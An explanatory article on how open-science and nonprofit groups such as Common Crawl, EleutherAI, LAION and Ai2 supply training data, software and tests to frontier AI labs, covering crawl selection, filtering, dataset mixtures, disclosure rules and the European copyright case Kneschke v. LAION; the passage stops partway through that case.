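# Open-science and nonprofit organizations as suppliers to frontier AI labs

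## The organizations, what they supply and what leverage means

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the training data, software, methods and tests they use come from volunteer groups, university teams and nonprofit institutes, most of which publish their work for anyone to take. These organizations are upstream suppliers, meaning their work goes into a model before the lab sells it. Many of them hold strong views about AI safety, so it matters whether supplying a lab gives them any say in what the lab does.

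### How a model is made, and where the suppliers come in

A developer starts with a corpus, a large collection of text or other material, much of it from the web. Common Crawl, a California nonprofit web archive, copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Volunteer collectives then filter raw web data to make it fit for training. The two best known are EleutherAI, which assembled a text corpus called the Pile, and LAION, which built sets of captioned images, the largest of which is LAION-5B.

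The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the corpus piece by piece. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with developers from 14 open model projects, describes this as the most resource-intensive stage. Pretraining requires data, computing power, a software framework and a model design, and it produces a "base model" with a general grasp of language. EleutherAI supplies a software framework for this stage called GPT-NeoX. BigScience, a research workshop, carried out the whole stage in public. More than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organizations built a model called BLOOM. The company Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French government subsidized their time on the Jean Zay supercomputer.

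Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of instructions with good answers, adjust it according to people's preferences between its outputs, and add filters against harmful outputs. Funded institutes and university groups both contribute to this stage. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, published a full post-training recipe, Tülu 3, in November 2024. Stanford researchers developed direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

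Testing happens alongside all of this work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. University groups wrote many of the standard ones, including MMLU, a Berkeley-led team's collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Among nonprofit evaluators, METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and Epoch AI runs benchmarks and collects data on the industry. Evaluators are unusual among the suppliers because they need the lab to give them access before they can test an unreleased model.

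The types overlap a good deal. LAION lists professors at Stanford and the Université de Montréal among its members, and its scientific lead runs a research group at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Several of these organizations release their own models, and "open" can mean two different things. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard by one of the builders of Ai2's OLMo models, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training, and run it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are open-weight. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and BigScience's BLOOM are fully open. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much but not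 all of the data.

Lambert also calls the fully open kind "open source", but usage varies. Linåker and colleagues note that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself.

A lab that gets only a model's weights can run, study or adapt that model. If it also gets the data and code, it can take a single part, such as a filter or a mixture of data sources, and use it in its own closed model.

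Datasets also vary in how open they are. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes corpora that an outsider could rebuild from the documentation, corpora that anyone can download, and corpora in which every component carries an open licence. It puts the Pile in the middle group, since anyone can download it but there is no claim that all its contents are free to reuse.

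### From GPT-3 to open substitutes

EleutherAI began as a reaction to GPT-3, an unusually large language model for its time, which OpenAI presented in 2020 and offered only through an interface it controlled. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Leahy had access to Google's AI chips through a research programme. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that the group "didn't actually expect to get very far."

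OpenAI had given few details of GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers had to assemble their own. They were dissatisfied with raw Common Crawl text and spent months building the Pile, which they published on New Year's Day 2021. They released GPT-Neo and GPT-J that year, then GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, which at its release was the largest English language model the public could download. Safety was among the motives from the start, because the founders believed outsiders could not study the dangers of such systems without access to one.

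LAION repeated the pattern with images. In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and kept the code, weights and data to itself. LAION's members told Falling Walls, a science foundation in Berlin, that this led them to start an open replication and to gather data for it. Their founder, Christoph Schuhmann, was a high school teacher in Hamburg. Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023) describes how the volunteers searched Common Crawl's pages for images with descriptive text. They had 3 million image-text pairs within a few weeks and 400 million after three months.

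In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) pointed to the Pile as the precedent for text. One of them, Aran Komatsuzaki, belonged to the groups behind both datasets. They wrote that they had closed the gap to the private datasets behind models like DALL-E. That was fair in number of images, but they showed that the data worked only on a much smaller scale, by training a DALL-E replica on about 7 million of the image-text pairs with one consumer graphics card.

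Phang and colleagues report that EleutherAI held nearly all its discussions in public, whereas LAION did much of its research on a second, private server before showing it, and BigScience used an invitation-only workspace. They add that neither LAION nor BigScience did much work on technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. They were writing about their own organization, EleutherAI, but its reading groups and published posts on alignment support their account.

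By early 2023 Leahy and Black had left EleutherAI to found Conjecture, an alignment organization, and other core members had taken jobs elsewhere. EleutherAI explained in its second retrospective that most of its volunteers could not sustain frontier research on top of a forty-hour working week. It incorporated as a nonprofit institute, with more than twenty regular contributors then working full-time.

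EleutherAI now lists 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its work falls into three parts:

- Open infrastructure, including GPT-NeoX, the Pythia models and the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed text.
- Science, mainly how models learn, what structures form inside them and how to evaluate them.
- Safety, including safeguards for open-weight models that still hold after someone retrains the model, and studies of failures such as deception.

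LAION remains active too. LAION's *News & releases* announces a 13-million-hour video dataset and a web-scale audio corpus.

### What leverage means

A lab may use an organization's work every day without owing it anything. To say when use turns into influence, it helps to have a definition of power, and a standard one comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defines the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. He then ties it to dependence in a short equation:

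P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In Emerson's theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls as those things become available elsewhere. Alternatives that are harder to obtain help less, so a substitute that takes a year to build reduces B's dependence less than one B can download immediately. Emerson left the exact formula to be settled by measurement, so his theory gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

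On this account, power is a property of the relationship between two parties. Calling EleutherAI influential means little without saying over whom, because the same corpus may be vital to a start-up and trivial to Google. A supplier that relies on a lab for money, computing power or access also gives the lab power over it, and Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage. Power is a potential that shows only when one side demands something the other would rather refuse. A long friendly relationship between a lab and a nonprofit is therefore poor evidence of whether either has power over the other.

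Emerson also described four ways a weaker party can restore the balance. A supplier facing a large lab can stop wanting what the lab offers or find other backers. It can also make the lab value the relationship more, usually by giving it status, or join with other suppliers, as workers do in a union, so that the lab has no other source. A lab that came to depend on one supplier would have the same options, and the obvious one is to find or build another source.

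Suppliers of data and software must meet two further practical conditions to have leverage. First, the supplier must be able to withhold the input or attach terms to it. Emerson assumes this when he writes of parties who can "grant or deny", but an organization that has already posted its files to the internet can no longer deny them to anyone. Second, the supplier must be able to see whether the lab keeps to the terms.

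In an invented example, a nonprofit has spent two years transcribing 50,000 hours of courtroom recordings, and a lab wants them for a legal assistant. The nonprofit offers the recordings on condition that the lab runs a certain safety test before each release, at a total cost of $1 million. The lab agrees because making its own set would cost $4 million.

Suppose a university releases a similar collection that is nearly as good, and the lab could make up the difference for $300,000. The lab needs courtroom speech as much as before, but it will reject the nonprofit's condition. Suppose instead that no rival exists, but the nonprofit put its files online for free in the first month. The lab still saves its $4 million and never has to consider the condition. Or suppose the nonprofit withheld the files until the lab signed, and the lab then quietly skips the tests. If the nonprofit cannot check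 whether the lab runs them, it has to rely on the lab's good faith.

### What labs disclose about their data

Labs used to describe their training data more fully. Baack and colleagues recall that Google did so for its T5 model and Meta for the first LLaMA, whereas outsiders know little about the data behind the companies' recent models. Copyright lawsuits are one of several reasons, and they have also made some public-interest developers more guarded.

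*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies. But they also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing information it used to publish. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so benchmark makers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or exposure to the questions.

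The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the rest by category. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, along with unidentified "specialized datasets" from GitHub and Hugging Face.

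The official template permits this. According to Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), a developer must name only public datasets that exceed 3% of the public data it used in a given medium. OpenAI, for example, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). If public datasets supplied 10 trillion of them, a dataset of up to 300 billion could go unnamed. The Pile's 800 gigabytes come to roughly 200 billion tokens, at about four characters each, so a lab could train on all of it without having to name it.

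The summaries also lack other details. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, assessed 38 of them that August. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages they used, and that none lists the specific websites it crawled. In AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table of grades, the highest-graded models are mostly fully open ones, such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

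A supplier can learn little from its own records about how its public datasets are used, because people who download them don't have to say. Google has acknowledged using LAION's images to help train two of its image generators, Imagen and Parti. Schuhmann told Bloomberg he believes other large companies do the same without disclosing it, but LAION has no way to check.

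## How nonprofit web archives become training data

Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008 and now exceeds 10 petabytes. Gil Elbaz left Google in 2007 and then founded the nonprofit because he worried that Google's store of data could make the company "a monopoly of innovation". He still chairs Common Crawl, and his family's foundation is its main funder. According to Common Crawl, it has about 18 staff, and Amazon hosts the files under a sponsorship programme, so downloads are free.

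Common Crawl's users were mostly researchers from many fields until OpenAI described GPT-3's training data in 2020, after which AI developers came to outnumber them. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) looked at 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 (64%) had used a filtered version of Common Crawl in pretraining. Some of the other 17 may have too, since several developers disclosed too little to tell.

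Most of the developers used a filtered version of Common Crawl that others had published, usually Google's C4 or the web portion of EleutherAI's Pile. Others have to filter the data because Common Crawl publishes it nearly raw. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech, for instance, needs a crawl that still contains it.

### Choosing the pages

Each crawl starts from a private database, which held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. Nagel (2022), the crawler's main engineer, explained in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* that new addresses come from the previous crawl, from a small side crawl just before the main one, and from the sitemaps that websites publish. An address drops out if the crawler has not come across it for 13 months.

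The crawler can fetch only a fraction of these pages, so it ranks web domains by a measure called harmonic centrality:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. For example, if three domains link directly to a local newspaper and four more reach it in two steps, its score is 3 + 4 × ½ = 5. Harmonic centrality counts all domains at the same distance equally, whereas Google's PageRank gives more credit for links from important sites. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality because it lets in less spam.

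The crawl includes more pages from domains with higher scores. Pages that the crawler has never fetched, or hasn't fetched recently, get extra points, and the entry threshold moves until the number of pages fits the limit for that crawl. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would contain more junk, because it would reach further down the ranking.

Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, fetched in two weeks. The pages take up 382 TiB uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The crawler had never before visited 767.9 million of the addresses, about 35% of the total. Common Crawl's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, still advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month, more than the whole November crawl.

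Common Crawl's own researchers have estimated how stable its selection is. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, treat each crawl as a draw from an urn whose contents slowly change. A share κ of the urn never leaves and turns up in every draw. Of the remaining domains, a share α survives from one crawl to the next, and each crawl catches a share c. The overlap between two crawls that are Δt rounds apart is then

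g(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^Δt

As the gap grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the overlap approaches κ. For 51 crawls between 2020 and 2025, the best fit for κ is about 0.4, so about 40% of the domains within the crawler's reach form a lasting core. The model is rough, and two ways of estimating c still disagree, which suggests that the domains outside the core differ considerably from one another. Whatever the exact split, the selection matters because no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

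Baack warns against calling the archive a copy of the whole web. Common Crawl's engineer told him that description was "absolutely not true" and that the share the archive captures is "very, very small". The archive isn't a representative sample either. The crawler works from the United States, so a multilingual site may serve it the English version. It never copies a full domain, and it obeys sites that block it, which in 2024 included Facebook and the *New York Times*. A page that people link to only on Facebook may therefore never enter the database.

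### From raw responses to plain text

Common Crawl publishes each crawl in three main formats. WARC files hold the server's full response, including the page's code. WAT files hold metadata, such as the links on each page, and WET files hold only the text that Common Crawl's software extracted. In November 2026 the compressed WARC files took up 87.78 TiB and the WET files 6.03 TiB, about 7% as much. Common Crawl also cuts off files at 5 MiB, a limit it raised from 1 MiB in March 2025.

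Starting from WET files saves developers a great deal of work, but the files include menus and other text outside a page's main content. Google used WET files for C4. For the Pile, EleutherAI instead extracted the main text from WARC files with a program called jusText, which gave better results. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi also extracted text from WARC files for its Falcon models, using a different program.

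### Filtering by language and quality

Most popular versions of Common Crawl are English only, so a language detector removes much of the crawl early in the process. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes how Microsoft and Nvidia built the MT-NLG model, reports that only about 25% of the documents in their crawls were in English and still had any text after extraction.

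The two main kinds of quality filter are hand-written rules and trained classifiers. Google used rules to build C4 from a single crawl, made in April 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists the rules. Google kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop and had at least three words, which excluded button text such as "Add to basket". It also dropped any page that had fewer than five sentences or contained a word from a public list of obscenities. About 750 GB of text remained.

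Such rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they remove some harmless text and keep some poor text. Baack cites research showing that the obscenity list removed harmless writing from LGBTQ communities, while thousands of machine-translated Japanese patents stayed in.

A classifier learns from examples of text that the developer considers good. Microsoft and Nvidia trained theirs on 800,000 positive examples, mostly Wikipedia articles and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 800,000 ordinary crawled pages as negative examples. It correctly classified 90.3% of the documents held back for testing. This shows that it can recognize text like the positive examples, but not that it can recognize good writing. Reddit's users are not representative of the general population, and Baack notes that the positive examples probably included upvoted links from its more toxic communities.

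OpenAI had used a similar classifier for GPT-3, and softened it with an element of chance. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on the model, gives each page a score s between 0 and 1 and keeps the page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution exceeds 1 − s. The probability of keeping it works out as

P = (2 − s)^−α

OpenAI set α to 9, so the filter always keeps a page that scores 1, but keeps a page that scores 0.5 only about 3% of the time and a page that scores 0 about 0.2% of the time. Microsoft and Nvidia chose a less strict α of 3, which under the same formula raises the last two rates to 30% and 12.5%. Their filter still removed around 80% of the text.

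### Removing duplicates

Websites copy one another and the crawler revisits pages, so a raw corpus contains many passages several times. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-copies, such as the same news story under two different headers, requires a measure of similarity. This is usually the Jaccard similarity J, the number of features two documents share divided by the number that appear in either.

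Nobody can compare hundreds of millions of documents pair by pair. Microsoft and Nvidia instead computed 260 short fingerprints per document, by a method in which the chance that two documents share a given fingerprint equals J. They arranged these in 20 bands of 13 and compared two documents only if all 13 fingerprints matched in at least one band. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − J^13)^20

This comes to 99.7% for documents with a similarity of 0.9, 68% for 0.8, and only 0.2% for 0.5. The companies then estimated the actual similarity within each group, treated anything above 0.8 as a duplicate, and kept the copy from the dataset they trusted most.

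Removing more duplicates does not always help. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), by the company Hugging Face, started from 96 crawls, which yielded about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. When the researchers removed duplicates across all the crawls at once, the last crawls processed lost most of their text, and what remained was mostly poor material that nobody had copied. A model trained on this remainder did worse than one trained on the removed text. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately worked better.

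Developers have not settled on one way to remove duplicate text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents and, after some filtering, removed exact copies across the whole pool. Ai2 then removed near-copies, and finally passages repeated in otherwise different documents.

### Mixing the sources

A developer usually adds smaller collections, such as books and Wikipedia, and decides how often training should draw on each. A source's share of the draws is its sampling weight, which can differ greatly from its share of the text. GPT-3 is the standard example. OpenAI cut 45 TB of compressed Common Crawl text down to 570 GB, added four other sources, and trained the model on 300 billion tokens from the mixture. The number of times training passes over a source is

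passes = weight × 300 billion ÷ size of the source

| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of all text | Sampling weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 | 4% | 22% | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% | 3.0 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on less than half of the Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia about three times. Its published figures are slightly inconsistent. The sampling weights add up to 101%, which rounding can explain, but the 2.9 passes reported for WebText2 imply a weight of about 18%, not the 22% listed.

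Common Crawl supplied 60% of the tokens GPT-3 trained on, or about 180 billion, making it by far the largest source. Baack and Common Crawl's website both put the share at more than 80%, but that figure is Common Crawl's share of all the text OpenAI assembled.

Developers decide how much of each source to use partly by experiment. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind compared seven mixtures for its Gopher model and chose one with 50% from its own web collection, 30% books, 10% C4 and 10% news. DeepMind then reduced these shares slightly to make room for Wikipedia and code. Ai2 ran similar tests for its Dolma corpus, using models with 1 billion parameters. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the models predicted web text about equally well whichever mixture they were trained on. Leaving out code made them worse at predicting code, and adding more academic papers and Wikipedia articles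 made them better at predicting academic prose.

### The Pile

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Pile* that a model would learn more from a mixture of many good collections than from web pages alone. They found that GPT-3 did poorly on several kinds of text, including academic writing. They combined 22 components totaling 825 GiB and gave a reason for including nearly every one.

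| Component | Size (GiB) | Weight | Why EleutherAI included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (filtered Common Crawl) | 227.1 | 18.1% | Text from many domains |
| PubMed Central | 90.3 | 14.4% | Medical applications |
| Books3 | 101.0 | 12.1% | Long-range context and storytelling |
| OpenWebText2 | 62.8 | 10.0% | Good general web text, chosen by Reddit votes |
| arXiv | 56.2 | 9.0% | Mathematics, and papers written in LaTeX |
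| GitHub | 95.2 | 7.6% | Programming tasks |
| FreeLaw | 51.2 | 6.1% | Full text of court opinions, in the public domain |
| Stack Exchange | 32.2 | 5.1% | Question answering |
| US patent backgrounds | 22.9 | 3.7% | Technical writing for lay readers |
| PubMed abstracts | 19.3 | 3.1% | Older and wider coverage than the full papers |
| Project Gutenberg | 10.9 | 2.2% | Older literary styles |
| OpenSubtitles | 13.0 | 1.6% | Natural dialogue |
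| English Wikipedia | 6.4 | 1.5% | Clean expository prose |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 7.8 | 1.2% | Practice in mathematics |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 5.5 | 0.9% | Conversation in real time |
| BookCorpus2 | 6.3 | 0.8% | Unpublished authors, so little overlap with other books |
| European Parliament proceedings | 4.6 | 0.7% | 21 European languages |
| Hacker News | 3.9 | 0.6% | Debate on niche topics |
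| YouTube subtitles | 3.7 | 0.6% | Several languages and educational content |
| PhilPapers | 2.4 | 0.4% | Abstract argument |
| US health research grants | 1.9 | 0.3% | Scientific writing |
| Enron e-mails | 0.9 | 0.1% | The style of e-mail |

Common Crawl supplies 28% of the text in the Pile, EleutherAI's training dataset, but only 18% of the training mix. The component that later caused the most trouble is Books3, over which authors have sued several companies. Shawn Presser, a developer, made it from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Dividing its total size by its average document length of about 538 KiB gives some 197,000 books. EleutherAI disclosed where the books came from and justified including them by what models can learn from long texts.

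To test the Pile, EleutherAI trained GPT-2-sized models on it, on raw Common Crawl, and on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The Pile model did better on every component of the Pile, as expected, since it had trained on the same kinds of text. Its better results on separate language tasks are stronger evidence of the corpus's quality.

The Falcon team disagreed that a model needs such curated collections. Its RefinedWeb paper reported that models trained only on web pages, after stricter filtering and deduplication, outperformed models trained on curated corpora. Baack credits the team with a more careful approach to unwanted content than most. The team blocked pages by address, starting from a list of 4.6 million addresses that the University of Toulouse keeps mainly for schools. But the team screened only for adult material and did not discuss what biases the list might have.

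### LAION-5B

LAION's volunteers found captioned images through Common Crawl's metadata files. The captions are descriptions that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them. Many had little to do with the picture, such as file names, and the volunteers had to discard them.

They did this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI had released in early 2021. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers u and a caption into another list v, and its training pushes the two lists to point the same way when image and caption belong together. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

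similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The score ranges from −1 to 1, though even a good caption seldom scores far above 0.3. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) kept English pairs scoring at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions.

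OpenAI had published CLIP but not the image collection behind it, so LAION built a similar dataset, using CLIP to score how well captions matched images. The score measures only that match, so a harmful image with an accurate caption passes. Researchers later found links to child abuse images in the dataset. LAION distributes links and captions, not the images, so each user has to download the images from the original sites.

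### FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma

Newer text corpora are far larger, and their makers put more effort into comparing filters. Hugging Face's FineWeb contains about 15 trillion tokens. To create a smaller subset, FineWeb-Edu, the company used Meta's Llama 3 to grade several hundred thousand pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to predict the grades.

DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) is both a competition and a dataset. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) gives entrants a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a fixed training recipe, so any difference between two entrants' models must come from how they selected the data. The organizers' own entry kept the tenth of pages that a classifier scored as most similar to helpful answers to questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the selected data answered 64% of MMLU questions correctly.

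Dolma is smaller, at three trillion tokens, but it is a full pretraining mixture of web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedia articles. Ai2 built it for its OLMo models and published it so that others could study how data affects a model.

### Which developers have reported using them

The table lists use that a developer has itself reported, in a paper or, for Stable Diffusion, in the description published with the model.

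| Corpus | Model and developer | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered by the developer | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 60% of samples |
| | LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | 67% of samples |
| C4 | T5 (Google, 2019) | Main pretraining corpus |
| | Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | About 10% of samples |
| | LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | 15% of samples |
| The Pile | MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2022) | 11 components, 61.5% of samples |
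| | LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | Books3, within a 4.5% share for books |
| LAION-400M | Imagen (Google, 2022) | About 400 million of 860 million image-text pairs |
| LAION-5B | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI and partners, 2022) | The English pairs, and selections from the full set |
| FineWeb-Edu and DCLM | SmolLM2 (Hugging Face, 2025) | Main sources of English web text |
| DCLM | OLMo 2 (Ai2, 2024) | Most of the pretraining text |
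| Dolma | OLMo (Ai2, 2024) | Pretraining corpus |

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) adds Google's LaMDA and UL2 to the models that used C4.

MT-NLG is the clearest case of large companies relying on volunteers. The eleven Pile components made up 160 billion of the 339 billion tokens in its training dataset, or 47%, and Microsoft and Nvidia gave these components extra weight because they judged them to be high quality. For the rest of their web text, the companies followed EleutherAI's method for Pile-CC and cited a download program by EleutherAI's Leo Gao.

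Meta trained LLaMA on public sources to show that a model could compete with the best ones without proprietary data (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). Meta had already filtered five crawls from Common Crawl itself, but it also included C4, a differently filtered version of Common Crawl, because adding a second version had improved the model in early experiments.

Meta's LLaMA paper, though among the most open from a large company, leaves gaps in its account of the training data. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt to rebuild LLaMA's corpus from that account. The RedPajama team had to guess at missing details, and set one quality threshold so that their Common Crawl portion would be about the size Meta had reported. They used Ai2's hosted copy of C4, and at first included Books3 but later withdrew it over copyright.

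Five months after LLaMA, Meta released Llama 2 and said nothing specific about its pretraining sources. Outsiders mostly have to infer what later commercial models were trained on. Paris and colleagues, for example, write that the web portions of the training data for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM are all based on Common Crawl. Published papers confirm this for GPT-3, the first LLaMA and Falcon, but not for every model under those names.

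Some inferences have a firmer basis. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers. Developers usually build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a sample of text into a new symbol. The order of the merges therefore holds clues to what the sample contained. If pairs that are common in computer code merge early, the sample held a lot of code. The researchers measured how common each pair is in different kinds of text, then solved for the mixture that best explains the order. They estimate that code made up 62.6% of the sample for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that non-English text made up 39.0% of the sample for GPT-4o's, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's.

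These figures describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. They also cover kinds of text rather than named collections, so an estimate that books made up 7.4% of GPT-4o's sample cannot show whether Books3 was among them.

The EU summaries for 2026 confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic still use Common Crawl, but neither company's summary lists C4, the Pile, FineWeb, DCLM or Dolma. Hugging Face hosts several of these corpora, so the unidentified datasets that Anthropic took from its site could include some of them, but that is a guess.

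Developers that use Common Crawl depend on it to different degrees. Baack notes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and more recently OpenAI run their own crawlers, while nearly every other developer that discloses its data uses Common Crawl. A university group or start-up that lost access would have no free alternative on the same scale.

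## Research exemptions in copyright law and the charge of data laundering

Most of the text and images in these collections belong to people who never agreed to their use in training models. The law in several countries lets researchers copy such material more freely than businesses can, yet businesses train on the resulting datasets. Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer, called this "data laundering" in *AI Data Laundering*, a September 2022 post on his blog, Waxy.

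### Baio's argument

Meta had just announced Make-A-Video, a model that turns a written description into a short video. One of its training sets was WebVid-10M, which researchers at the University of Oxford had gathered for non-commercial research. In *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, Willison (2022) described the search engine he built for the set's ten million preview clips, which were scraped from the stock agency Shutterstock. Baio's other main example was the image generator Stable Diffusion. University researchers in Munich developed it using captioned images from LAION. Stability AI, a company that had helped to fund the work, sold access to the model.

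Baio saw the same route in both cases:

1. A university or nonprofit copies protected works in bulk, for research.
2. It publishes the collection, or a model trained on it, often on terms that let anyone reuse it.
3. A company, which may have paid for some of the work, uses the collection or model commercially.
4. Creators who object struggle to hold anyone responsible, because the collector was doing research and the company did not collect the data.

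For the charge to hold, companies must use the collections, and several have said they do. The collector must also have a legal protection that the company would lack if it did the copying itself. That protection must then benefit the company, either because the law extends it to the company or because creators have no practical way to sue. Baio wrote before any court had ruled on the last two points, and he acknowledged that the law was unsettled.

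His Stable Diffusion example is stronger than his Make-A-Video example. Stability AI was selling access to Stable Diffusion, while Meta's research lab had used academic data from WebVid-10M for Make-A-Video but had not turned it into a product. But LAION does not look like a willing launderer. Knowing Machines' *Models all the way* points out that LAION's home page advised against using its data for finished industrial products, and that developers largely ignored the advice.

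### The European exceptions for text and data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) quotes the definition of such mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Germany put the two exceptions into sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act.

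| | Article 3 (section 60d) | Article 4 (section 44b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Mainly research organizations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any text and data mining |
| Access to the works | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can a rights holder opt out? | No | Yes; for online works, in machine-readable form |
| How long copies may be kept | As long as the research needs them, stored securely | As long as the mining needs them |

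A company can therefore mine text and images in Europe without help from a nonprofit, but it must respect opt-outs. The main advantage it could gain from data laundering is the ability to ignore them.

The directive already addressed something like Baio's charge. An organization loses its research status if a company both has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. A company may therefore fund a nonprofit, even heavily, without endangering the exemption, provided everyone else gets the results on the same terms. Publishing a dataset for free is thus a good defence against the charge of serving a sponsor, although it also gives the data to every other company.

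German law also limits what researchers can pass on. Section 60d lets them share their copies with a defined circle of people for joint research, and with outsiders who check the quality of that research, but not post the works online for everyone. LAION avoids this problem by publishing links and captions rather than the images themselves. The Pile contains the text itself, and a German nonprofit that published Books3 could not rely on section 60d.

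If a stock agency adds a valid machine-readable opt-out to its site, the research exemption still allows LAION to download a photograph there, check it against its caption and list the link. A company that wants to train on the photograph must download its own copy from the agency. LAION's exemption does not cover that download, and the opt-out prohibits it under section 44b. The company does get a checked list of links, however, and if it downloads the images outside Europe, a German court may have no authority over what it does with them.

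### Kneschke v. LAION

The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested these rules after finding one of his pictures in LAION-5B. In the second half of 2021, LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of the picture from a stock agency's website, used software to compare it with its caption, and recorded the link and caption in the dataset. Kneschke asked the Regional Court of Hamburg to forbid such copying, with a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. The court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024, and Pesch (2025) published an abridged translation of the judgment with a commentary.

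The judges agreed with Kneschke that the download was a reproduction and needed a legal basis. LAION first invoked an exception for temporary copies, saying that its software deleted the files automatically. The court rejected this argument because LAION had not said how long it kept the files, had programmed their deletion itself, and had deliberately downloaded the pictures to analyse them.

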